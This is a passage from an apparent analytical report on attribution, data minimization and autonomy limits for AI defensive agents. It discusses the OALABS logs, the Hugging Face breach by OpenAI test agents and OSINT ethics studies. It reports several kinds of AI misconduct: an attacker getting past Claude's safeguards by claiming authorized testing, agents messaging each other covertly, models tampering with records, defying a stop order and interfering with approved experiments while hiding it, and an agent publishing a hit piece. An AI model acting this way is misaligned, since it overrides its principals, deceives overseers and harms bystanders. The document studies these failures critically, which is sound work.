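One case in the 2018 report closely resembles incident response. Police were investigating the hacking of two email accounts and wanted to identify the customers behind seven IP addresses. Someone made a series of errors when typing the request into the provider's system, and IPCO says that officers visited three addresses based on the wrong data. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes a child abuse case in which an official selected 2019 instead of 2018 as the date for the lookup, and police arrested an innocent customer.

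The latest figures are in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*, published in December 2025. Public bodies made 345,567 authorizations for communications data in 2024, and there were 1,730 reportable errors, equal to 0.50% of that number. About 42% of the errors involved a wrong identifier and 27% a wrong time or date. IPCO investigated nine as potentially serious and decided that none was serious.

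Some of the apparent progress since 2017 may be real. Since that year, investigators have had extra checks by colleagues, which IPCO says greatly reduce the risk when people apply them properly. But an error is legally "serious" only if it causes significant harm to the person affected, and officers still went to the wrong address in four of the nine cases. One of these visits, in a child grooming investigation, happened after a provider supplied a shortened IP address with a warning attached. Another followed a mistake about the time zone. The 2017 totals for serious errors seem to include wrongful visits, so the fall to zero may partly reflect a different judgment of harm. IPCO still says that linking an IP address to a property or person carries the biggest risk of a serious error.

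The 0.50% covers every kind of communications data, including phone records, so it isn't the error rate for IP addresses. It also includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. If a provider correctly names the customer whose hijacked streaming box relayed an attack, the lookup doesn't count as an error, even though the customer is innocent. American courts have also had to deal with the difference between the subscriber and the person responsible.

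An agent could prevent some of these mistakes by copying the address and timestamp directly from the log, converting the time zone and comparing the request with the original record before anyone sends it.

Neither the experiments nor the British figures measure how often agents name the right suspect in a live incident. Most of the experiments used people who had left plenty of information about themselves and weren't trying to mislead anyone, while IPCO's cases involve officials with legal access to providers' records. A company's agent normally has only a few traces, some of which the attacker may have planted. Testing agents on past incidents in which a court established who was responsible would help, but it would leave out attackers who were never caught, who are probably the hardest to identify.

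## The OALABS investigation of June 2026: what to collect, keep and publish

Most attackers leave too little behind for anyone to name them with confidence. In June 2026 the malware research group OALABS described an attacker who had left his own résumé. His name was in files the researchers already had, so they didn't have to search the web for it. They still had to decide what to do with the name, and with the private data of people in the same files who hadn't attacked anyone.

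### An intruder's working directory

The case began when a friend of OALABS found that an intruder had taken over the friend's server and was using it to attack other organizations. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the friend downloaded the intruder's entire working directory before cleaning the server. The intruder had been running two AI coding agents there, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both had saved their sessions on the server, including the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning.

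There were more than 1,000 sessions, so the researchers had Claude write a tool called ASF Triage to sort them. Claude's safeguards interrupted this work several times. The attacker had little trouble with safeguards. Across all his sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex one, and he usually got past the flags by rewording the request and insisting it was part of an authorized security test.

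The logs documented breaches of at least 14 companies. For each one, Claude had written a report on how the attacker got in and what the stolen data might be worth. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that nothing in the logs confirmed that he made any money, so a quick warning might still have prevented some of the harm.

He had also asked Claude to help edit a résumé containing his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address to the agent.

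### Two people in the same logs

The attacker had stolen this copy of Claude Code from a software developer, along with the developer's sessions. OALABS noticed that the file dates went back months before the attacks. When ASF Triage put the sessions in order, the early ones were about website design and other harmless projects. The attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February he copied the whole server to one he controlled. The researchers could date this because he had used Claude in the break-in, and Claude had logged it.

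A defensive agent that only checked whose logs these were might well have named the developer. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) explains that the folders of such coding agents can contain login tokens and account identifiers. In a stolen installation, these may well belong to the theft victim. The directory also held other people's stolen copies of Claude in compressed archives, so the developer was not the only bystander.

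The date of a session is usually enough to tell whether it was the developer's or the attacker's. Sessions from before 2 February belong to the developer, and those on the attacker's own server after 16 February are presumably the attacker's. In the two weeks between, both could have been using the same installation, so someone would have to look at what each session was about or where its user had connected from.

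The evidence against the man is still far better than anything the Cline agent had against the researcher it accused. Someone who had merely copied his methods would not have produced his résumé and home address in the same set of sessions, but someone who wanted to frame him could have. *Lab Notes*, an April 2026 post on Claude Code logs as evidence, warns that these logs have no protection against tampering, so an intruder who controls the computer can change them. An attacker who had stolen other people's files may also have had their résumés. The man is probably the attacker, but confirming it would require the internet provider's records or a search of his computer.

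Help Net Security's account describes him as a young man and names his city, but it does not name him, the developer or any of the 14 companies. It also does not report whether anyone warned the companies and the developer or went to the police, which matters more than most of what it covers.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Mythos Buster* says that OALABS published the full session logs. This is probably a mistake, since OALABS's overview describes only collecting and analysing them. Publishing the whole transcript was the right choice in the Cline case, where it mostly recorded the investigator's own agent at work, but releasing the OALABS logs would have exposed the developer's work and the victims' passwords.

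### Data minimization in five stages

Data minimization means collecting, using, sharing and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. European and British law requires it, as a later section explains. The investigation had two possible purposes, protecting the victims and naming the man, and they required quite different data.

It was reasonable for the server's owner to copy everything, because cleaning the server would have destroyed the evidence and nobody knew yet which files mattered. Passing everything on is harder to justify. According to HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, Claude had copied entire company databases, invoices and personal data to a machine the attacker controlled. To warn the companies, researchers need the session logs and enough of each database to tell whose it is, but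 not the customer records inside. An owner in this position could hold back the databases and the archived copies of Claude, and send a list of file names instead. Naming the man required no extra collection, since his résumé was in the logs.

A **search** can be much narrower than the collection. The attacker's agent had written a report on each victim, including the stolen credentials, and had ranked the companies in a list called "Goldmine". Searching for those files would produce most of the list of people to warn without opening the résumé. Searching for résumés and home addresses helps only to identify the attacker, and opening his LinkedIn profile would be an identity lookup. An AI tool needs explicit limits here because agents often link records to people without being asked, as Ko and colleagues found. If the tool sends the logs to a model in the cloud, another company receives the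 victims' data.

The analysis had to separate the attacker from the developer, but it didn't have to identify either of them. Researchers could label them "user A" and "user B" and set aside the sessions from before 2 February after checking only their dates. Working out the attacker's home city from his IP address, or comparing his working hours with local time there, adds nothing to the list of victims.

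The developer needs a warning, so somebody has to know who the developer is. OALABS could have sent the account identifier to Anthropic, which could then have cancelled the stolen login and contacted the account's owner without the researchers needing the developer's name. The same would work for the owners of the other stolen copies.

**Sharing** depends on who receives the data, but none of the recipients described here needs the attacker's name. A breached company needs to know how the attacker got in, what he took and which passwords to change. One victim ran a payment server holding close to 70 bitcoin, and the attacker had copied its encrypted wallet and was trying to crack the password. The owner needed to be told immediately so they could move the money. Hosting companies need the addresses of the servers he was using.

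The public doesn't need his city either. He ran his tools on a server he had broken into, so blocking traffic from the city would not have stopped him. He probably used that server to avoid being traced, as Ahmed (2026) suggests in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*. Naming a large city doesn't identify him by itself, but it narrows the search for people who know him. The city also got plenty of attention, including a place in the three-point summary at the top of TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

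The simplest **retention** decision is to delete the copied databases once the victims have what they need. The researchers can keep the indicators of compromise and a description of the methods for years, because these contain little personal data. The developer's sessions are harder to decide about, because they help to prove that two people used the installation. If the man were ever charged, his lawyer might need them to argue that someone else was responsible. It would be better to keep one complete copy locked away, ideally with the police, and to delete it by a fixed date if no case follows. The researchers could then work from a copy without the developer's sessions.

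Deletion dates will matter more as these collections grow. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes "a significant corpus" of attackers' prompt logs, which the hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). If some of these logs also came from stolen installations, the corpus may include the private work of developers who don't know anyone has it.

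### Huntress and the attacker who signed up for a trial

Huntress, a security company, had already faced some of these choices in July 2025, when someone looking for antivirus software clicked on its advertisement, started a free trial and installed its monitoring program. Such programs, called endpoint detection and response (EDR), record what happens on a computer to detect attacks. The program soon raised many malware alerts. Huntress analysts found that the computer's unusual name had appeared in several earlier incidents, decided that its user was an attacker, and removed the program 84 minutes after installation.

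The investigation helped defenders. It led Huntress to 20 more compromised accounts, and the company found that the attacker's infrastructure had accessed 2,471 accounts over two weeks. Huntress needed the machine name, the server addresses and the login records to make these findings.

Huntress published much more than that on 9 September, in a blog post about the case that drew on browser history from late May to 9 July. The post described the attacker's searches, translations and interest in particular banks, and charted how many hours a day the attacker worked. Huntress blacked out the names of two victims and did not name the attacker, whose location it said it didn't know.

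The post also said that several attackers might have been sharing the machine, though Huntress had no solid evidence either way. If so, the chart that seems to show one person working 14-hour days combines several people's work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Accidentally Exposes AI-Powered Operations* made the findings sound firmer, reporting that Huntress had confirmed the attacker's "identity" and had observed them for three months. Huntress had only matched a machine and monitored it for less than an hour and a half, and the older material came from saved browser history.

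Many defenders liked the post, but it also drew angry criticism. In *Huntress Endpoint Detection and Response “does an (alleged) Kaspersky”*, Muffett accused Huntress of doxing a customer (publishing someone's private information) after deciding on its own that the customer was "evil". SC Media quoted critics who called it a "complete invasion of privacy". It also reported that the head of another security firm had asked whether Huntress had a duty to alert the authorities once its work had gone from incident response to collecting intelligence.

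Huntress replied the same day. It said that every EDR company has to monitor system activity, that its own privacy policy and terms explain this, and that it must respond to threats and educate the community. It had chosen to publish data that reflected threats and could help defenders. Two days later it corrected the post, which had suggested that the attacker had removed the program.

The reply is a good answer to anyone surprised that EDR software can see so much. Customers install it for monitoring, and a vendor that ignored malware on their machines would be failing at its job. But the reply doesn't explain why defenders needed a chart of someone's working hours, and it doesn't address the question about the authorities. Someone who installs a security product agrees to be monitored for protection, not to have their browser history published in a blog post. Muffett's word "dox" goes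 too far for a post that named nobody, but he was right that Huntress alone decided who had lost a customer's normal privacy. Huntress had strong evidence this time, but the same decision about a legitimate security tester, whose computer may also be full of attack tools, could expose an innocent customer and that customer's clients.

### Who should get the name

The case for publishing methods is strong, and publishing them is just as useful if no one is named. Researchers may not be able to find or reach every victim, but a company that reads the published indicators can check its own logs. OALABS also showed defenders that attackers steal entire AI agent installations and that the logs can reveal what the attackers did next.

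Deterrence is the best argument for naming someone. Attackers who see others exposed may decide the risk is too high, although they may also just learn to delete their logs. Public naming can also put pressure on police who have done nothing. Journalists sometimes do it. In February 2026, the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security published an investigation into the real identity behind a hacker's nickname. But unlike a reporter, a security vendor may have the data only because a customer trusted it, and a good story about catching a hacker also sells its product.

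The police, unlike readers, can follow up a name by seeking the provider's records for the home IP address and, with a warrant, examining the man's computer. If the name turns out to be wrong, far fewer people will have heard it than if it had been published. But the suspect, the servers and the victims may all be in different countries, and it's possible that no police force will take the case. Even then, the victims could change their passwords and the hosting companies could shut down his servers.

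Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) roughly follows this division. The company publishes case studies under codes such as GTG-50014 and shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners. OALABS could have done much the same by publishing the methods, warning the victims directly and giving the résumé only to the police.

A defensive agent that sorts such logs can follow the same policy. It would extract the victims, stolen credentials and server addresses. If it found a résumé, it would note which session contained it, leave the name out of its report and let a human decide whether to send that session to the police. A later section describes a stricter design that keeps the name sealed until enough evidence accumulates.

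## The Hugging Face breach and what a defensive agent may do alone

The OALABS researchers had to decide who should get an attacker's name. In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, stopped a break-in and learned a week later that there was no human attacker to name. The Hugging Face case is a good guide to which decisions a defensive agent has to make quickly and which can wait for a person.

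### A weekend attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorted security alerts and that this triage raised the alarm. On Monday 13 July the security team cut off the intruder's network access. The company then fixed the weakness that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

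Hugging Face also ran AI agents over the attacker's logs, which held more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It calls reconstruction by hand "impractical" in its later technical report, extracts of which skybrian (2026) reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The attacker had also disguised much of its traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the decoded logs contained, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze.

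The AI triage deserves a little less credit than the first disclosure gave it. According to noze, several monitoring tools noticed something during the attack, but nothing combined their signals or raised their priority in time. The triage probably made the connection late. That delay was harmful because the intruder went from a first foothold to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 44% of the recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 July, and noze says the intruder gained access to the company's source code on Sunday. If someone had disconnected the network on Saturday night, the code might have stayed private.

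Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The intruder accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of hacking skill, and some records of search queries.

### Two companies compare notes

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they used or who ran them. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it a day earlier, based on a talk by the company.

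On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Responders traced it to agents taking a test of hacking ability, and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

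The companies solved the case by matching credentials, an account and a server name, without an identity lookup. The match was much stronger evidence than the shared technique in the Cline case, because few outsiders could have held credentials stolen in this breach. The server name alone could also have meant that OpenAI was another victim.

A search for a human culprit would have gone badly because the agents had worked through other people's accounts, using credentials left exposed on the internet. OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four services. The agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two. One agent also found 14 credentials for Hugging Face itself in a public dataset. The agents ran the attack mainly from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging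 Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face had to amend its technical report to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised.

The owners of these accounts were victims or bystanders. A defensive agent could have traced any of them and found a real name, a plausible job in technology and perhaps an interest in AI. In the earlier precision formula, p is the share of cases in which an agent could find the true attacker. Here p was zero, and any name would have been wrong, because about 700 AI agents had joined the attack and no human had directed their steps.

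Hugging Face's report to law enforcement shows how to avoid this, because the company reported an incident, which doesn't require a suspect. After the source of the breach became known, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, and quoted its chief executive as believing there was "no malicious intent". Investigators can easily add new facts to an incident report. If the report had accused the owner of an exposed account, officers might have visited that person first, as they visited the wrong addresses in Britain.

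### Models that refused to help

To analyze the logs, the responders first sent them to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked many of the requests because they contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers.

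Hugging Face complained that safeguards blocked its forensic work while no usage policy bound the attacker. The complaint is fair, and OALABS had run into the same problem. But a provider that receives a stream of attack commands can't easily tell who is sending them. The attacker in the OALABS case got past Claude's safeguards by insisting that his work was authorized. A model that accepted anyone's claim to be a responder would also help attackers like him.

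A better solution is for providers to vet defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a program that gives approved security teams fuller access to its models, but only after the attack. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it did not argue against safeguards as such.

Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company. But no outside provider can see how the model handles personal data in the logs, so the company has to set and enforce limits on that handling itself.

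### Ranking the possible actions

Almost everything Hugging Face did to stop the attack affected only its own machines and credentials. Other defensive actions can affect outsiders, and mistakes in them are harder to correct. The table ranks six actions roughly by how much an error could harm outsiders and how easily someone could undo it.

| Action | Who suffers from a mistake | Can someone undo it? | May the agent do it alone? |
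|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address or isolate a machine in the company's own network | The company, its users and others behind a shared address | Yes, usually within minutes | Yes, with an automatic time limit |
| Suspend an employee's account | The employee and their colleagues | Mostly, though suspicion may linger | Yes, briefly, to protect a compromised account |
| Notify a provider | The provider's customer | Partly, if a correction arrives before the provider acts | Only to report leaked credentials to the service that issued them |
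| Report a person to the police | The person and their household | Rarely in full | No |
| Publish a name | The person, and others with the same name | No | No |
| Enter another party's system | The system's owner and anyone whose data is on it | Often not | No |

Even the first row needs some care, because isolating a computer is reversible but wiping it destroys evidence. When OpenAI's responders took a compromised server offline on 5 July, they also preserved its storage, and a defensive agent should do the same. It could also do a dry run of a risky command before executing it. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini said that every destructive command the attacking agents sent to the company's cloud systems was a dry run.

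Suspending an account is a bigger step because it affects a particular person, and the recorded reason matters a lot. The agent can justify the suspension as protecting the employee, because someone may have stolen their password, without accusing the employee of an attack. Current products such as Blackpoint's agent, described earlier, already act on accounts without waiting for approval.

A company cannot control what a provider does with its message. The provider might close an innocent customer's account, which could be worse than the original attack if the customer is a small business. Reports that accuse a customer should therefore go through a person. Reporting leaked credentials is safer because the service that issued them can check them itself. OpenAI's message of 20 July reported leaked credentials, and it also revealed the source of the breach.

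Entering another party's system comes last partly because it may be illegal, as a later section on United States law explains. Hugging Face may have come close to this. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's description of retrieving some of the attacking agents' logs from the hijacked program on Modal during a "counter-intervention". The passage doesn't make clear whether the program's owner had agreed. The whole reconstruction relied on these logs, but the system belonged to another victim and could have held that victim's own data. A person should ask the owner or the hosting company for the logs, and an agent shouldn't have the tools to fetch them.

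### When speed is worth a mistake

The argument for letting agents act alone is that attackers now move at machine speed. How much that matters depends on the action. Let q be the probability that the agent's suspicion is right, D the damage that it prevents by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and W the cost of acting on a wrong suspicion. Acting at once is worthwhile if

q × D > (1 − q) × W, or equivalently q > W / (W + D).

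Suppose, with made-up numbers, that isolating a healthy server by mistake does 1 unit of harm and leaving a compromised one connected overnight does 50. The agent should then isolate a server if it is more than about 2% sure (1/51) that the server is compromised. Wrongly disabling an employee's account might do 5 units of harm, which raises the threshold to about 9% if leaving a compromised account active also does 50. A wrongful police report might do 1,000 units of harm, and waiting until morning to send a correct one might do 1. The agent would have to be about 99.9% sure before sending a report, and none of the identification experiments described earlier showed that an agent can be that reliable on real attackers.

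Publishing a name is an even clearer case because it doesn't stop an attack in progress, so D is close to zero and there is no reason to hurry.

The formula understates the harm isolation does when it happens constantly. With a 2% threshold, an agent could isolate dozens of healthy servers for each compromised one. An attacker who knew the threshold could also set off false alarms to make the defensive agent take the company offline. The agent therefore needs a cap on how many machines it can isolate before a person steps in. D also depends on how long that person takes to respond. If Hugging Face's new alerts work, they weaken the case for automatic containment, because the agent will rarely have to wait until Monday for a response.

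More autonomy might not have stopped this attack sooner. Hugging Face's tools rated the early signals as less serious than they were, so an agent that acted only on serious alerts would not have acted on them.

People can also be too cautious. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the hacking test, which were using a server as an unofficial message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the 5 July shutdown, OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI admitted that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

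Pausing an internal test wastes some computing time and delays some results. An agent allowed to do just that might have prevented the whole breach, and if it had been wrong, someone could have restarted the test the next morning. Requiring human approval makes more sense for actions that are hard to reverse than for every action.

### Agents that contact outsiders unprompted

A defensive agent might not follow the table on its own. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes test scenarios in which users were doing something seriously wrong and the model had command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative". In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic warned, without giving a percentage, that in such scenarios the model would "frequently" take bold action, including locking users out of systems and sending mass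 emails to journalists and law enforcement.

Anthropic advised caution with such instructions. BGR reported that one concern was that the model might act on incomplete or misleading information. That's a serious problem in incident response. A defensive agent sees evidence of crimes all day, often has a command line, and may well have instructions to take initiative. Some of its evidence comes from attackers, who may have planted it.

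A later study, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, measured a subtler kind of disclosure. The experimenters gave Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, a company's documents about surveillance and targeting and asked it to improve an email to investors. The model could improve the email, refuse, or add its own concerns to it. It added concerns in 65% of runs. When the experimenters removed the ethically troubling material, the rate fell to 35%, roughly three times the drop from any other single change.

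They also varied who would receive the email. The model disclosed its concerns to a reporter in 29% of runs, to a regulator in 23% and to the company's landlords in 11%, all less often than to people with a larger financial stake. If its only aim had been to alert someone who could stop the abuse, the regulator should have ranked higher. The model's explanations didn't help much, because it endorsed many motives at once and the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect. Asking an agent afterwards why it contacted someone is therefore a poor way to predict when it will do so again.

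*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments. In one scenario, an agent works on the laptop of a founder who is closing a startup and hiding from the investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the investors his misleading figures. After finding stronger evidence, it passed details from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but while he was away it warned investors not to rely on the figures.

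The warning was accurate and probably in the investors' interest, but it used private files without permission, went against an explicit order, and could not be taken back. Lynch and colleagues argue that refusing further help is safer, because the model may be wrong about its user's guilt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules for their models also call for this.

The study gives no rate for such warnings. In the same scenario, GPT-5.5 failed in a different way in 13 of 20 runs, tampering with company records to hide the payment. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one. The same model can thus help conceal a fraud in one run and expose it in the next, so a company can't count on either behavior.

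Another scenario tested whether agents would interfere with their employer's work. The agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company and objects to an experiment, but its managers approve it anyway. Each of the 12 models interfered without permission in some of its 20 runs, for example by putting the experiment on hold. GPT-5.5 interfered in seven runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in five, and both told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them.

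These numbers may overstate the danger in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produce failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's output in 12 runs mentioned that it might be in a test. None of the experiments involved incident response, so nobody knows how often a defensive agent would contact the police or a journalist on its own. A company can still prevent such contact, however strongly the agent's analysis implicates someone, by allowing it to send messages only to the security team and a short list of services that accept reports of leaked credentials.

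### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In early 2026 an AI agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, by name. He had rejected the agent's code, and it then researched him and wrote the post. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the agent software that the tampered Cline release installed. Its anonymous operator had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, not as a defensive system. The maintainer's follow-up on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent's posts contained obvious factual errors.

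The operator later came forward, still anonymously, and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The operator said they mostly sent the agent short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". This account can't be checked without the agent's full logs. The maintainer estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had only pretended to be an agent.

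The agent's instructions were fairly mild. They told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right, but also not to be nasty or leak private information. That last rule didn't prevent the attack, perhaps because the agent could research its target from public sources. A rule that covers only private information would be just as weak in a defensive agent, which can find a suspect's name, employer and old forum posts in public sources.

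The agent could publish to its own blog without approval, and this permission mattered more than the wording of its instructions. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. A defensive agent could do more harm, because readers might mistake its post about a suspected attacker for the finding of a real investigation.

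The maintainer was more careful with the operator's identity than the agent had been with his. He found clues to the operator's location and background but decided not to publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record.

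## What open-source intelligence ethics asks of incident responders

The matplotlib maintainer found clues about the agent's operator and relied only on his own judgment in deciding not to publish them. Security teams that use open-source intelligence (OSINT) often face similar choices. They can consult some written ethical guidance, and two studies from the Technical University of Darmstadt examined what the people involved want. The researchers were developing OSINT tools for Germany's computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which handle security incidents for public bodies and other organizations.

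### What the tools' builders and users care about

*Values and Value Conflicts in the Context of OSINT Technologies* (Riebe, Bäumler and colleagues, 2023) uses value sensitive design, a method in which designers find out what matters to the people a technology affects, including those who never use it. Two values conflict if they call for incompatible designs and neither always takes priority.

The team first searched four databases for papers published up to May 2021 and found 73 that described building an OSINT tool for cybersecurity. About three quarters of the tools mainly gathered news of threats, such as newly discovered vulnerabilities, and Twitter was the most common source. Eleven tools could identify particular users or communities, for example in hacker forums or among employees who might turn against their employer.

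Only 11 of the 73 papers, some of them about those same tools, discussed ethical, legal or social issues. A few argued that a tool avoids ethical problems if it uses only public data. Others described precautions. One team studied how easily attackers could trick a company's staff, and left individuals out of its reports because a named employee might face discipline. Another, which studied criminal marketplaces, collected only text from the cybercrime sections and avoided personal information.

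The Darmstadt team then interviewed nine people for an average of 74 minutes each. Five worked at CERTs and three at other organizations that might use the tools. The ninth regularly posts security information on social media, so the tools might collect those posts. The team also held a focus group with seven members of its own research project.

Of the ten values identified in the transcripts, accuracy (69 passages), security (68) and efficiency (67) came up far more often than accountability (27) or privacy (25). This is mostly because eight of the nine interviewees were users or likely users of the tools.

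The team found eight conflicts. Four involved efficiency, which conflicted with privacy, accountability, freedom from bias and users' control over the software. Privacy also conflicted with CERTs' interest in holding and using data about individuals. Transparency conflicted with developers' commercial interests, and also with security, because attackers who know a tool's sources can feed it false data. Accuracy conflicted with trust because, as one CERT employee pointed out, a trustworthy source can still publish nonsense.

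The focus group discussed whether a tool should show who wrote a post, which could help an analyst investigate further but might break data protection rules. One CERT employee said that the data should ideally be "completely without personal reference", and that some CERTs may not legally automate the analysis of public sources at all.

Riebe and colleagues recommend using specialist security sources, deleting data at set intervals, and having software make a first assessment before an analyst, who can see its criteria, makes the final decision. *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (Riebe, 2023), the dissertation that includes both studies, reports that relying on networks of experts reduced the data collected and also improved the system's performance. This works for news about vulnerabilities, where the experts know most, but it probably won't help an agent identify a stranger.

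The study's biggest weakness is that only one interviewee represented everyone whose data the tools might collect, and that person posts security information for strangers to read. The interviewee was uneasy about tools collecting private data but apparently not public data. Someone whose username turned up in an attack script might feel differently. The tools under discussion also gathered threat news, and the team called for separate research on investigation tools.

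### What the German public accepts

For *Privacy Concerns and Acceptance Factors of OSINT for Cybersecurity*, Riebe, Biselli and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,093 people in September 2021 to hear from more of those affected. The sample matched the German population in age, gender, education, income and region. Respondents rated statements about OSINT from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the team combined related answers into scores.

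Respondents were most supportive of letting the police analyse public information to pursue crimes, and less supportive of using artificial intelligence in the analysis. About 72% knew that others could analyse what they shared online, but only 51% knew about open-source intelligence (OSINT), and 49% were neutral on its use by government agencies.

A regression, which estimates how each factor relates to acceptance when the others stay the same, gave roughly this result:

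acceptance = 1.38 + 0.63 × perceived need + 0.05 × perceived threat + 0.02 × privacy behaviour − 0.06 × privacy concern

Perceived need means believing that OSINT helps protect society. Privacy behaviour means taking precautions such as encrypting messages. Its effect on acceptance was too small to distinguish from zero. The four factors together explained 63% of the variation in acceptance. Going from the lowest to the highest score for perceived need raised predicted acceptance by about 2.5 points, whereas going from the least to the most worried about privacy lowered it by only 0.25 points.

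The strong relationship between need and acceptance comes partly from overlap between the questions. One "need" statement was that analysing public posts increases public safety, and one "acceptance" statement was that government use of OSINT would help increase cybersecurity. Anyone who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second. The relationship therefore doesn't by itself show that people hardly care about privacy as long as they think the tools are useful.

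People who knew more about OSINT were also more accepting of it if they had few privacy concerns, but knowledge made almost no difference among those with strong concerns. Riebe and colleagues take this as support for telling the public what the tools collect. Openness is a good idea anyway, but a single survey can't show that it changes minds, because people who already like security technology may read more about it.

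The survey also provides little evidence about naming suspects. Its questions concerned security agencies, the police and rescue services, not a company's own agent, and none asked whether a tool should identify an individual. Doxing appeared in the questionnaire as one of the cyberattacks respondents might fear. Police use was popular, which gives some support to leaving identification to the police.

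The results are also five years old. Kaufhold, Bäumler and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Threat Awareness, Protective Measures and Communication Preferences in Germany*, compared three national surveys from 2021 to 2024 and found only minor changes, so Germans' sense of the threat may not have changed much. But the tools' capabilities have changed greatly. Even strong public support wouldn't settle the question, because everyone shares the benefit of better security while a wrongly named person bears most of the harm.

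### Whether public information is fair to use

There are good arguments for the view that public information is fair to use. People who post publicly allow strangers to read their posts, and most of the German respondents knew that others could analyse those posts. Attackers can read the same pages, so a ban would hold back only defenders. Public information also exposes serious wrongdoing. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a handbook from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, describes how public photos and videos help investigators get around governments that control access to evidence. A rule that allows the use of public pages is also easy to program, since an agent can tell whether a page needs a password.

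But plenty of public information comes from someone other than its subject, such as a friend who may have posted it or a thief who may have leaked it. What counts as public also keeps changing. *Balancing National Security and Privacy* (Oerlemans and Langenhuijzen, 2025) describes OSINT tools with paid modules that give intelligence services access to commercial data, including the locations of mobile phones, which the phones' owners did not publish in any ordinary sense.

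The best-known alternative is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as medicine, education or friendship. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient.

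Nissenbaum uses the parameters to answer the claim that "public is public". When courts put their paper records online, the recipients expand from the few people with a reason to visit the courthouse to anyone with a search engine, even if defenders of the change can say that nothing new has become public.

The same comparison works for the password attack. Suppose the username in the script belongs to a programmer whose published code the attacker copied.

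| Parameter | When the programmer published the code | When the agent reports a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The programmer | The programmer, or a stranger with the same username |
| Sender | The programmer | The company's agent |
| Recipient | Other programmers | The security team and perhaps the police |
| Type of information | A username and some code | A real name linked to a crime |
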